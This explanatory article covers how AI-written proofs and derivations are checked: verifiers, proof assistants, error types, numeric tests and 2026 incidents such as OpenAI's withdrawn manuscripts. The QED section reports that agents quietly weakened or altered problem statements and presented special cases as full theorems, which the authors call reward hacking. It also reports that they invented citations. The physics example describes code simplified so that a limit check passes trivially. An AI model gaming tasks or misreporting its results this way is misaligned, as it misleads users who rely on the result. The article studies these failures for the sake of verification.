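# How AI systems check their own mathematical proofs and derivations

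## What it means to check a proof without outside feedback

A mathematical proof is a logical argument that settles whether a statement is true. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs at the level of published research faster than mathematicians can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen.

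Environmental feedback is a signal from outside the reasoner that shows whether an attempt worked. In a program, a sign error has a fair chance of showing up early, and a faulty sorting routine returns a list in the wrong order the first time somebody runs it. In chess, a bad move can lose a piece or the game. Writing down a false lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main one, produces no such signal, so the next steps of the proof can build on the error.

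Liu thinks the comparison between mathematics and chess fits contest problems reasonably well, because the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive to practice on. It fits research badly, because a research problem may have no solution within reach of known methods, and it is hard to tell whether a partial result has any value or whether a long proof is entirely correct. One wrong lemma also wastes all the work that depends on it.

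### Proofs, derivations and verifiers

The strictest definition of a proof goes back about a hundred years, to David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) states it as a sequence of formal statements ending in the theorem. Each statement B either belongs to a fixed set of logical axioms or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A ⇒ B". For example, if the sequence already contains "n is even" and "if n is even, then n² is even", the next statement may be "n² is even". A patient person with no mathematical talent could check such a proof because, as *Thinking Machines* (2025) points out, one can always decide whether each rule was applied correctly.

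Mathematicians almost always write informal proofs, in ordinary mathematical language for a human reader. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly followed Hilbert's system. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe informal proofs as "often incomplete, saturated with tacit assumptions and gaps". The reader fills in what the author left out. This works well enough between colleagues, but a harmless omission can look exactly like a hidden error on the page. A formal proof has no such gaps, and it is written in a formal language so that a program can check every inference.

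A derivation is a series of symbolic steps that turns one expression or equation into another, as when a physicist uses an equation of motion to find a formula for the period of a pendulum. Each line has to follow from the lines above it, as in a proof, but a derivation usually ends in a formula that one can test with numbers.

The generator is the model, or the role a model plays, that writes the proof, and the verifier is the model or role that judges it. A verifier can fail a correct proof (a false reject), which wastes work, or pass a wrong one (a false accept), which can mislead everyone who later relies on the result. Liu therefore wants a verifier to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping its rate of rejecting valid ones under a small tolerance.

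A single accuracy figure may not show whether a model can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges with olympiad backgrounds grade more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. They then tested models as verifiers on 292 such proofs, of which 36% were correct. A program that rejected every proof would have scored 64% on that test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, and the later GPT-5 scored 89.3%.

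For formal proofs, the verifier can be ordinary software. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Users rarely write out every elementary inference. Instead they call tactics, small programs that find the steps and assemble them into a complete formal object called the proof term. A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, then checks the proof term and accepts or rejects it. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel still checks whatever a tactic produces. The Rocq Prover manual calls the underlying principle the de Bruijn criterion, which says that the code everybody has to trust should be small and clearly separated from the rest. This design does not protect against a fault in the kernel itself.

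### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Many tests of mathematical ability in AI skip the working and look only at the final answer, since a program can compare two numbers in no time. Here is a solution that would pass:

1. 3 − x = 1
2. −x = 3 − 1 = 2
3. x = 2

The answer, x = 2, is right, because 3 − 2 is 1. Line 2, −x = 2, is wrong, because subtracting 3 from both sides of 3 − x = 1 gives −x = −2. The step to line 3 is also wrong, because −x = 2 would make x equal to −2. The two sign errors cancel, so a grader with an answer key gives full marks, and substituting x = 2 into the first line doesn't reveal them. But anyone who uses "−x = 2" somewhere else is relying on a false equation.

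Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, identified six ways a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. It may cancel the 6s in 16/64 and get 1/4, or find x = −5 instead of 5 when the question only asks for |x|. It may try n = 1, 2 and 3 and conclude that the pattern always holds. In a "miracle step", the correct expression appears without justification after confused working, possibly because the model has memorized the answer. When the researchers made their small test model answer without working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems where it had earlier made a miracle step, against 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty solution.

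How often right answers come with bad reasoning depends on the model and on how strict the grading is. Dekoninck and colleagues compared models from 2025 on contest problems with final answers. When a valid proof was also required, accuracy fell by only 8% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro but by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3, although the two had scored about the same on answers alone. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They attributed 8.2% of the right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21% from GPT-5.5 and 44.1% from the much older GPT-4.1 to shortcuts, such as guessing a formula from memory and then fitting its constants. Across all solutions, right and wrong, the rate of shortcuts rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest set.

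In these last figures, Ren and colleagues count any solution that bypasses the skill a problem targets as a "hack", so some hacks are sound mathematics. In one of their examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product and searched nearby. This is a valid argument because a number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves the answer correct. The true rate of hacks by their definition is probably higher than reported, because their automatic detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified.

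A correct final answer can also make a verifier less likely to reject flawed reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 solutions with correct answers, changed one number in the middle of each, and gave both versions to three AI judges. The judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered copies. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also barely changed the acceptance rates. Two of the three judges became strict only when the researchers changed the final answer.

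This also matters for training. The usual method lets a model attempt a problem many times and reinforces whatever led to an answer that matches the key. Mang and colleagues warn that this reinforces miracle steps when they lead to the right answer. Proof tasks have no separate answer to match, because the question already states the conclusion. Every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes, sound or absurd, can end with the sentence "there are infinitely many primes". Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) add in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers make poor verifiers, often calling a proof valid despite obvious flaws. Their own system gets its reward from a trained verifier instead of an answer key.

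### What remains when there is no feedback

Checking a proof without outside feedback means checking it without a test suite, an opponent, a laboratory measurement or an answer key. The reasoner can still use the rules of logic and arithmetic to gain assurance, by rereading the proof, running a mechanical calculation or formal check, or having others read it.

Re-reading is the easiest check to arrange and catches some slips, but the reader still holds the beliefs that produced the mistake. In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, three of four models were less accurate when checking their own proofs than when checking other models' proofs. Liu makes "the author is not the referee" a rule for building proof-writing systems.

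A mechanical check does not depend on anyone finding the argument persuasive. If a derivation claims that two expressions are equal, a computer can evaluate both at a few values of x, and one clear mismatch refutes the claim. Agreement at those values supports the claim but does not prove it. Sometimes, though, a calculation can settle the question. The Jacobian conjecture said, roughly, that a polynomial map must be reversible if its Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches space near each point) is a nonzero constant. Liu recounts that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found with the model Claude Fable 5: an explicit map with constant determinant that sends different points to the same place. Anyone can confirm this by computing, without knowing how the model found the map. Most theorems are claims about infinitely many cases and cannot be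 settled by a calculation like this, so a complete mechanical check requires a formal proof.

Other readers, whether models or people, can notice what the author missed, but they also fill gaps in arguments without meaning to. *LogicGraph* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, contains a solution that draws a conclusion from two facts but omits the rule that connects them. It reports that its formal verifier rejected the step but the AI judges passed it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically himself. He finds that their objections often save time, but he does not treat their agreement as settling the matter, since their errors are not independent.

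Human readers also make mistakes. When two of the judges recruited by Dekoninck and colleagues graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, the chance of agreement is (1 − p)² + p², which gives p of about 5%. Assuming independence probably understates the error rate, because two judges who overlook the same subtle gap count as agreeing.

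A proof assistant does not fit neatly into this scheme because it gives feedback from outside the reasoner. A model can submit a formal proof, receive an error message and try again. But the feedback covers only the inferences. According to the Lean manual, when the kernel accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. If someone means to prove a claim about all whole numbers but types one about even numbers, Lean will still accept a correct proof of the typed claim. In the strictest check the manual describes, the user writes the theorem statement separately in a trusted environment, and a tool compares it with what the submitted proof establishes.

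No single check covers everything, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least time and money, and stop once one finds a real error. Evaluating a formula at a few points takes seconds. Having a model judge a proof costs little: Dekoninck and colleagues paid between $3.79 and $135.47 for 292 test proofs, depending on the model, or roughly 1 to 46 cents each. According to Liu, a run of OSVerify, in which one AI agent proposes errors and another decides whether they are real, takes one to five hours. Formal proofs can be very long; the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 reportedly runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Experts' time is even scarcer. The order below is approximate, and a short algebraic identity may be quicker to formalize than to discuss.

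1. Test formulas and special cases by calculation.
2. Ask the generator to review its own proof.
3. Give the proof to a separate verifier, ideally one trained to find errors.
4. Check the proof one step at a time.
5. Repeat the review and see which objections hold up.
6. Write a formal proof and run it through a proof assistant.
7. Compare the formal statement with the original claim.
8. Ask an expert to read the proof.

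## How errors enter AI-written mathematics and stay hidden

Human mathematicians also make most of the errors described here. The examples are far simpler than research mathematics so that each error is visible in a line or two. In a real manuscript, the same kind of error may be forty pages away from the theorem it undermines.

### Common kinds of error

The smallest error is a wrong sign or constant. The equation x² + 2x + 5 = 0 has no real solutions because its discriminant, b² − 4ac, is 4 − 20 = −16, which is negative. Someone who writes 4 + 20 = 24 by mistake will conclude that it has two. A wrong constant may do no harm. If a proof only needs a quantity to stay finite, it doesn't matter whether the upper bound is 3 or 6, but it does matter if the next step needs the quantity to stay below 5.

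Here is a proof with a missing case. Every prime number p is odd, so p − 1 and p + 1 are neighboring even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product, p² − 1, is a multiple of 8. This works for every odd prime but fails for 2, because 2² − 1 is 3. Missing cases are often at the edge of a definition, where a number is zero, a set is empty or two points coincide.

Another easy mistake is to show something for one input and then use it for all of them. The crude version generalizes from examples. For instance, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41². In a subtler version, the proof fixes a number x and correctly finds a constant C that is at least as large as x², then a page later uses the same C for every x. No constant works for every x, because x² grows without limit. The value of C depends on x, but the notation doesn't show this.

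Citations can go wrong in two ways. An author may cite a real theorem but ignore its hypotheses. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that goes from a negative value to a positive one must equal zero somewhere in between. The function 1/x is −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1 but never equals zero. The theorem doesn't apply because 1/x is undefined at x = 0. An author may also cite a source for a theorem it doesn't contain. By Lagrange's theorem in group theory, the size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group. A proof might wrongly cite it for the converse, that a group has a subgroup of every size that divides its own, but one group with 12 elements has no subgroup with 6.

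The word "clearly" can hide a gap of any size in a proof. Suppose someone wants to prove that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions share a color. They add the regions one at a time and write, "Clearly, we can always rearrange the colors so that one is free for the next region." That sentence skips the entire difficulty of the problem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed a computer to prove the four color theorem in 1976 because they had reduced it to more cases than a person could check.

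Finally, a proof can be correct but prove a different statement from the one asked for. Suppose the task is to prove something for all continuous functions, and the proof opens with "let f be a smooth function". Every later step may be right, but the proof doesn't cover continuous functions with corners, such as |x|.

### Failures on research problems

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how several of these errors arise in practice. QED is an open-source system of AI agents that tries to write proofs for open research problems. Before and while developing it, the researchers ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) on research-level proofs and identified seven recurring failures.

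Bad citations were one source of error. When no separate agent checked them, "a high percentage" of the citations from Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 contained errors. The models made up theorems, credited results to the wrong source, gave web addresses that did not exist, or cited real sources that did not contain the claim. A proof that relies on an invented lemma can be otherwise logical, so a reader who checks only the reasoning will miss the problem.

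The agents also wrote out long proofs of well-known lemmas and then passed over the new, difficult part with "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify". Someone skimming such a proof sees the detail and may assume that the hard step was worked out with the same care.

Sometimes the agents changed the problem by swapping "for all" and "there exists", adding an assumption, weakening the conclusion, or proving a special case and presenting it as the full theorem. An and colleagues consider this a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the user wanted. A proof of the easier statement looks as complete as a proof of the original.

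When a step got hard, the agents tended to drop their plan and try a completely different one, without working out whether the first plan was wrong or they had only carried it out badly. This mostly wastes time, but it could also leave a lemma from an abandoned plan in a proof where the lemma's assumptions no longer hold.

The last three failures concern checking. A model that checks a proof in the same session in which it wrote it tends to accept its own arguments, and even in a separate session the same model often missed subtle flaws. A single agent told to check the problem statement, citations, structure and every step at once also missed serious faults. A system that relies on one model has all of that model's blind spots. To address these problems, QED splits verification into stages and can use several models.

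This list comes from developers' experience with models that stronger ones have since replaced. Apart from the remark about citations, it gives little idea of how common each failure was, so it is more useful as a guide to where to look for errors. A reviewer can compare the theorem word for word with the original question, look up each cited result, and find the hardest step before reading the rest of the proof.

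### The October 2026 withdrawals

On October 6, 2026, one day before the withdrawals, OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. Its internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and Liu reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI warned in the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website.

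Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) summarizes the company's withdrawal notice. A single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other papers depended on, so OpenAI withdrew all three.

*Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, one of the withdrawn manuscripts, deals with a case of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Mathematicians can detect certain features of such a shape with methods related to calculus, and the conjecture predicts that those features come from smaller polynomial shapes inside it. Weil classes are a well-known test case. An abelian eightfold is a higher-dimensional relative of the surface of a doughnut, so nobody can spot an error by drawing one. Signs in this kind of geometry often record orientation, and a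 wrong sign can make two terms add when they should cancel.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to 金融界, a Chinese finance site, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), the changes included repairing proofs, correcting the statements of results, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating an outdated citation. Some of these changes fixed mathematical errors, while others were closer to routine edits. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't fix.

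Together, the withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of the 722, or 2.4%. The true share with errors is probably much higher, because nobody could have read most of the collection in so little time, and Liu reports that OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

### Why later steps give no warning

The quadratic equation from earlier shows how a paper can build on a wrong sign without running into trouble. Suppose Paper A makes the slip and announces that some real number r satisfies r² + 2r + 5 = 0. Paper B takes this as given and continues:

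1. r² = −2r − 5
2. r³ = −2r² − 5r (multiplying by r)
3. r³ = −2(−2r − 5) − 5r = 10 − r (substituting line 1)
4. So some real number satisfies x³ + x = 10.

Each step in Paper B is valid if r exists, so a referee who reads only Paper B and trusts Paper A will find nothing wrong. Testing the final theorem with a calculator will also confirm it, because 2³ + 2 = 10. But the lemma used to prove the theorem is false. 2 does not solve the original equation (4 + 4 + 5 is 13), and neither does any other real number.

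Suppose Paper C uses the same lemma to conclude that the curve y = x² + 2x + 5 crosses the x-axis. Its reasoning is as valid as Paper B's, but its conclusion is false.

A program would have exposed the slip because it would have had to compute r. With the wrong discriminant, the usual formula gives r = −1 + √6, or about 1.45, and substituting that into r² + 2r + 5 gives 10 instead of 0. Paper B never computes r. It only manipulates the symbol, and those steps can be carried out whether or not the number exists.

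Someone who looks in the right place can always find a contradiction. Here, rewriting the equation as (r + 1)² + 4 = 0 shows that no real r satisfies it, because the square of a real number is never negative. But nothing in Paper B gives a reason to rewrite it. The calculation that exposes a contradiction may be far removed from the steps in the proof, and in research mathematics it may also be much harder than this one. Similarly, in the two dependent OpenAI papers, checking the steps after the faulty construction would not necessarily have revealed that the construction had failed.

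The writing doesn't help much either. Compare these two sentences:

- Since f is continuous on [0, 1], it has a maximum there.
- Since f is continuous on (0, 1), it has a maximum there.

A standard theorem says that every continuous function on the closed interval [0, 1] attains a maximum. The same claim is false for the open interval (0, 1), which leaves out the endpoints, because f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as one likes there but never reaches it. A language model can write either claim in the same confident style. When a human author makes a mistake, the referee can sometimes find it by looking where the writing is muddled, but a model can write up a mistake as smoothly as everything around it.

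In First Proof, a February 2026 test, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research for AI systems to prove. Scientific American reported that several solutions looked credible at first, but experts began questioning them almost as soon as the organizers revealed the answers. According to Liu's later summary, expert review found about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model correct. Most assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent.

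### How small error rates add up

Long proofs need a very low error rate. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and each step is right with probability 0.995, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are right is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

On average, such a proof contains one wrong step (200 × 0.005 = 1), and nearly two-thirds of such proofs contain at least one. The table gives the chance that every step is right for proofs with other lengths and error rates.

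| Chance that each step is right | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

For 95% of 200-step proofs to be free of errors, the author can get only about one step in 3,900 wrong. Building on other papers has the same effect as adding steps. If a 200-step paper relies on another paper of the same length, and each step in both has a 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that everything is right falls to about 13%.

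Real errors are not independent. They tend to cluster where the mathematics is hard, so the share of proofs without errors can be higher than the table suggests. For example, if one 200-step proof in ten contains ten errors and the other nine contain none, the average is still one error per proof, but 90% of the proofs are sound. Also, 0.37 is the chance that every step is right, not the chance that the theorem is true. An author can often repair a wrong step, and a wrong remark doesn't affect the proof if nothing depends on it.

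### A measured error rate from early 2026

One of the clearest counts of wrong AI proofs comes from a study of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Early in 2026, researchers ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems database listed as open. Aletheia writes informal proofs, checks them and revises them. After this checking, 212 candidate solutions remained. Human mathematicians graded them and reached a clear verdict on 200:

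| Verdict | Candidates | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the proofs were therefore false accepts by Aletheia's own checking.

How bad this looks depends partly on how hard the problems are. Of the 700 problems, Aletheia produced a wrong solution for 137 and a technically correct one for only 63. It would have solved most textbook exercises, so a similar tendency to accept bad proofs would have made a much smaller share of the final list wrong. If a system rarely finds correct proofs, even a small rate of false accepts can leave much of its output wrong.

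The 50 proofs in the middle row were valid, but they relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have meant, often one that made the problem trivial. For example, someone might ask for whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³ and forget to exclude zero. Then 0³ + 5³ = 5³ is a correct but useless answer. Here the fault may lie in the wording of the question, so comparing the proof with that wording would not reveal it, and the checker has to know what the question was meant to find out.

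*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that five of the 13 good answers were apparently new solutions and that the solutions to the other eight problems were already in the literature. Liu counts four problems that Aletheia solved on its own. GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems in January 2026, but one of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

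Those figures describe early 2026, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's Pro models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, with resolving many Erdős problems. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results from an early version of its Astra model, three of them on Erdős problems. The model also wrote a formal proof of each result in Lean. OpenAI said finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000.

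These are lists of successes, so they don't show how many wrong proofs the newer systems also produce. The QED project is a better comparison because An and colleagues counted the candidates too. Using GPT-5.5, QED wrote 214 candidate proofs for research problems. Its verifier accepted 17, and the experts who had supplied the problems agreed that all 17 were correct. By comparison, 68.5% of Aletheia's accepted proofs turned out to be wrong.

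Seventeen proofs is a small sample, however. If the proofs were independent, a verifier whose accepted proofs were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of accepting 17 correct proofs in a row. They were probably not independent, since QED produced original solutions for only five of its 18 projects, and several of the accepted proofs may have been for the same project. It is also unclear how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

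## Testing symbolic derivations by calculation

A wrong sign like the one behind OpenAI's withdrawals is hard to spot by reading, but if a computer can evaluate the formula, testing it with a few numbers may reveal the error. The tests below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest.

### Substituting numbers

Suppose a model expands a cube and writes

(x + y)³ = x³ + 3x²y + 3xy² − y³.

Setting y = 0 turns both sides into x³, so the formula passes no matter how many values of x are tested. At x = 1 and y = 1, the left side is 8 and the right side is 6, and that one failure is enough to refute the identity. To find where the derivation went wrong, a checker can evaluate every line at these same values and look for the first one that disagrees with the line before it.

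Different expressions often have the same value at 0, 1 and −1, which people like to use for tests because the arithmetic is easy. Terms vanish at 0, and x² equals x³ at 1. The false identity x³ = x holds at all three values. Setting x equal to y is also a poor test because it hides any mistake that swaps the two variables.

Random points are safer, and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds how often they fail. *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026) states the lemma for a polynomial of degree d that is not identically zero. If each variable's value is chosen independently and uniformly from a finite set S, the polynomial equals zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S. According to *On zeros of a polynomial in a finite grid* (2015), Øystein Ore had proved a special case by 1922, before the papers by Zippel (1979) and Schwartz (1980) that gave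 the lemma its name.

To use the lemma, subtract one side of the identity from the other. If the identity is false, the difference is a nonzero polynomial, and the test misses the error only if the random point happens to be one of its zeros. Computers often do this in a finite field, where the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p and only the remainder after division by p counts. This keeps the numbers small and avoids rounding. For a difference of degree 20 and p = 2³¹ − 1, the chance of missing the error is at most

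20 / 2,147,483,647 ≈ 0.0000000093,

or about one in 107 million. A second independent point brings the bound below 10⁻¹⁶. With a single variable the reason is easy to see, because a polynomial of degree 20 has at most 20 roots, and the other two billion or so values all expose the error. The bound holds however awkward the error is, because the checker draws the points without regard to the formula.

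The lemma covers polynomials, and fractions of polynomials once the checker has cleared the denominators. It gives no guarantee for roots, logarithms or trigonometric functions. For example, the rule √(x²) = x holds at every positive number but fails at x = −3, where the left side is 3, so a program that draws its test values from 1 to 1,000,000 will never find the error.

### Special cases, units and degrees

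A general formula should agree with simpler results that people already know. Take two masses that hang from either end of a rope over a light, frictionless pulley. The first mass accelerates downward at

a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂),

where g is the acceleration of free fall. With equal masses nothing moves, and with m₂ = 0 the first mass falls freely, as it should. But the wrong formula a = g(m₁ − m₂)/m₁ also passes both tests. It fails when the masses trade places, which should only reverse the direction. With 2 kg and 1 kg it gives g/2, and with 1 kg and 2 kg it gives −g.

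In a 2026 account on Anthropic's website, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. Claude did not know which checks to run, so Schwartz named the field's standard ones, including limits in which the new formula should match an older approximation. Each check revealed bugs in the equations or the code and took Claude only about five minutes. However, one limiting test could not detect errors in the physics, because Claude had simplified the code so that it multiplied a known result by a correction factor. Setting the factor to 1 returned the known result whether or not the physics was right.

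Checking units takes even less work. The period of a pendulum of length L is 2π√(L/g) for small swings. Dividing meters by meters per second squared gives seconds squared, and the square root gives seconds. Writing √(g/L) instead gives "per second", which is visibly wrong. Checking units won't reveal a missing 2π, because 2π has no units. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) reports that models mix SI units with natural units, in which physicists set the speed of light to 1. In natural units E = mc² becomes E = m, so a unit check won't reveal a missing factor of c².

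Pure mathematicians can compare degrees in the same way. Every term in the expansion of (x + y)³ must have total degree 3, so this check catches an incorrect term x²y² but misses the wrong sign in −y³. For matrices, the checker compares the number of rows and columns. Under the grading instructions in *ReasFlow* (2026), a multi-agent system for applied mathematics, any derivation with mismatched matrix dimensions, a reversed inequality, or an average moved inside a nonlinear function scores zero out of 50 for logic. A numerical example can quickly expose the last mistake. If a fair coin toss pays 0 or 2, the average payment is 1, so the square of the average is 1, but the average of the squares is 2.

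Checking a derivation by calculation does not test its starting equation. *PhysElite* (2026), which examines how models fail on olympiad physics problems, separates errors in signs and unit conversions from cases where the model misreads the setup or applies a law outside its valid conditions. If the first equation describes the wrong situation, every later line can still follow from it correctly, and the numbers will agree.

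### Working backwards from the answer

Solving an equation can be hard, but checking a solution only takes substitution. Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x² = x + 6, which has solutions 3 and −2. Substituting 3 into the original equation gives √9 = 3, which is true, but substituting −2 gives √4 = −2, so −2 is a false solution introduced by squaring.

Substitution can't detect a missing solution. Dividing x² = 3x by x leaves x = 3, which passes the check, but loses the solution x = 0. Many problems require every solution, and showing that none are missing is harder than showing that a given one works.

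A model can similarly check an integral by differentiating its answer, because differentiation follows fixed rules while integration often needs ingenuity. If it gives x sin x + cos x as the integral of x cos x, differentiating gives sin x + x cos x − sin x, which is x cos x. This check doesn't catch mistakes in how the model then uses the antiderivative. For example, −1/x passes as an antiderivative of 1/x², but using it to integrate 1/x² from −1 to 1 gives −2, which can't be right because 1/x² is never negative. The true area is infinite because 1/x² grows so quickly near 0.

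### Searching for a counterexample

A program can test a claim about all whole numbers by checking small cases, but it may miss a larger counterexample. For example, suppose the claim is that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40, so a program that stopped at n = 30 would find no exception.

Checking every case up to a fixed limit can miss a counterexample, however high the limit. The numbers n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 have no common factor until n reaches a 52-digit number, which is too large for a computer to reach by counting up from 1. Finding such exceptions requires using the structure of the problem or a method that learns where to look. Liu describes systems in which a model proposes examples and a program scores them, and thinks they work best when the goal is a computable number. Agents can also look for counterexamples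 by reasoning. In one of Liu's cases, about polynomials attached to matroids (structures that generalize independence among vectors), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra alone gave an incomplete answer, but Rethlas, an agent that runs a generator and a verifier in a loop, found a counterexample in five hours using GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Recomputing with algebra software

A computer algebra system manipulates symbols by programmed rules. SymPy, a free Python library, can expand the cube from the first example, or subtract one side of an identity from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. It makes far fewer slips over pages of algebra than a person or a language model. But familiar rules often hold only under certain conditions, and both language models and algebra software can apply them when those conditions aren't met.

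| Rule | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| √a · √b = √(ab) | a = 4, b = 9: both sides are 6 | a = b = −1: the sides are −1 and 1 |
| arctan x + arctan y = arctan((x + y)/(1 − xy)) | x = y = 0.5: both sides are about 0.927 | x = y = 2: the sides are about 2.214 and −0.927 |
| If ax = b, then x = b/a | a = 2, b = 6: x = 3 | a = b = 0: every x is a solution |
| 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x) | x = 0.5: both sides are 2 | x = 2: the sum is infinite and the right side is −1 |

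The first two rules fail because of branch choices. Every nonzero number has two square roots, and infinitely many angles have the same tangent, so software has to pick one by convention. In the arctangent example, the two sides can differ by π, but not for numbers between 0 and 1, so a checker who tries only those will miss the error. The conventions can also make a correct formula appear to fail. Most people would give −2 as the cube root of −8, but Python evaluates (−8)^(1/3) as roughly 1 + 1.73i, which is also a cube root of −8.

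The third rule involves dividing by a quantity that might be zero. A solver that returns b/a is right unless a is zero, a value that random testing will almost never pick. The fourth rule needs a convergence condition. The algebra that leads to 1/(1 − x) looks the same for every x, but the infinite sum converges only when x is strictly between −1 and 1 (or, for complex x, inside the unit circle).

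Rounding can make a test reject a true statement or accept a false one. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. It also gives 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2, so a program that requires exact equality would reject the true statement that the sum is 0.3. Programmers therefore ignore tiny differences, but then a test can accept a false statement, such as the claim that e^(π√163) is a whole number, when it is actually less than a trillionth away from one. Exact fractions avoid the problem where they are available. Otherwise, the checker can repeat the calculation with 50 or 100 digits, since a difference caused by rounding shrinks as the precision rises and a real difference remains.

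### Results that carry their own check

For some theorems a calculation is the whole proof, most often when the theorem claims that something exists, because the author can produce an example. Two of the best-known AI results of 2026 are of this kind.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map that takes three complex numbers (x, y, z) to three others:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
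- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, a map must have a constant, nonzero determinant and send two points to the same image. The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Checking the other two components takes one line each. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), has the same image.

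Checking the determinant takes more algebra. At the origin it can be computed by hand, because six of the nine partial derivatives are zero there, and the result is −2. The claim is that it equals −2 everywhere. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives the degrees of the three components as 7, 6 and 4, so their derivatives have degrees of at most 6, 5 and 3, and the determinant has degree at most 14. A random test would therefore miss an error with probability at most 14/(2³¹ − 1). An algebra system can remove even that risk by expanding the determinant exactly. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the determinant in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day or so of the announcement.

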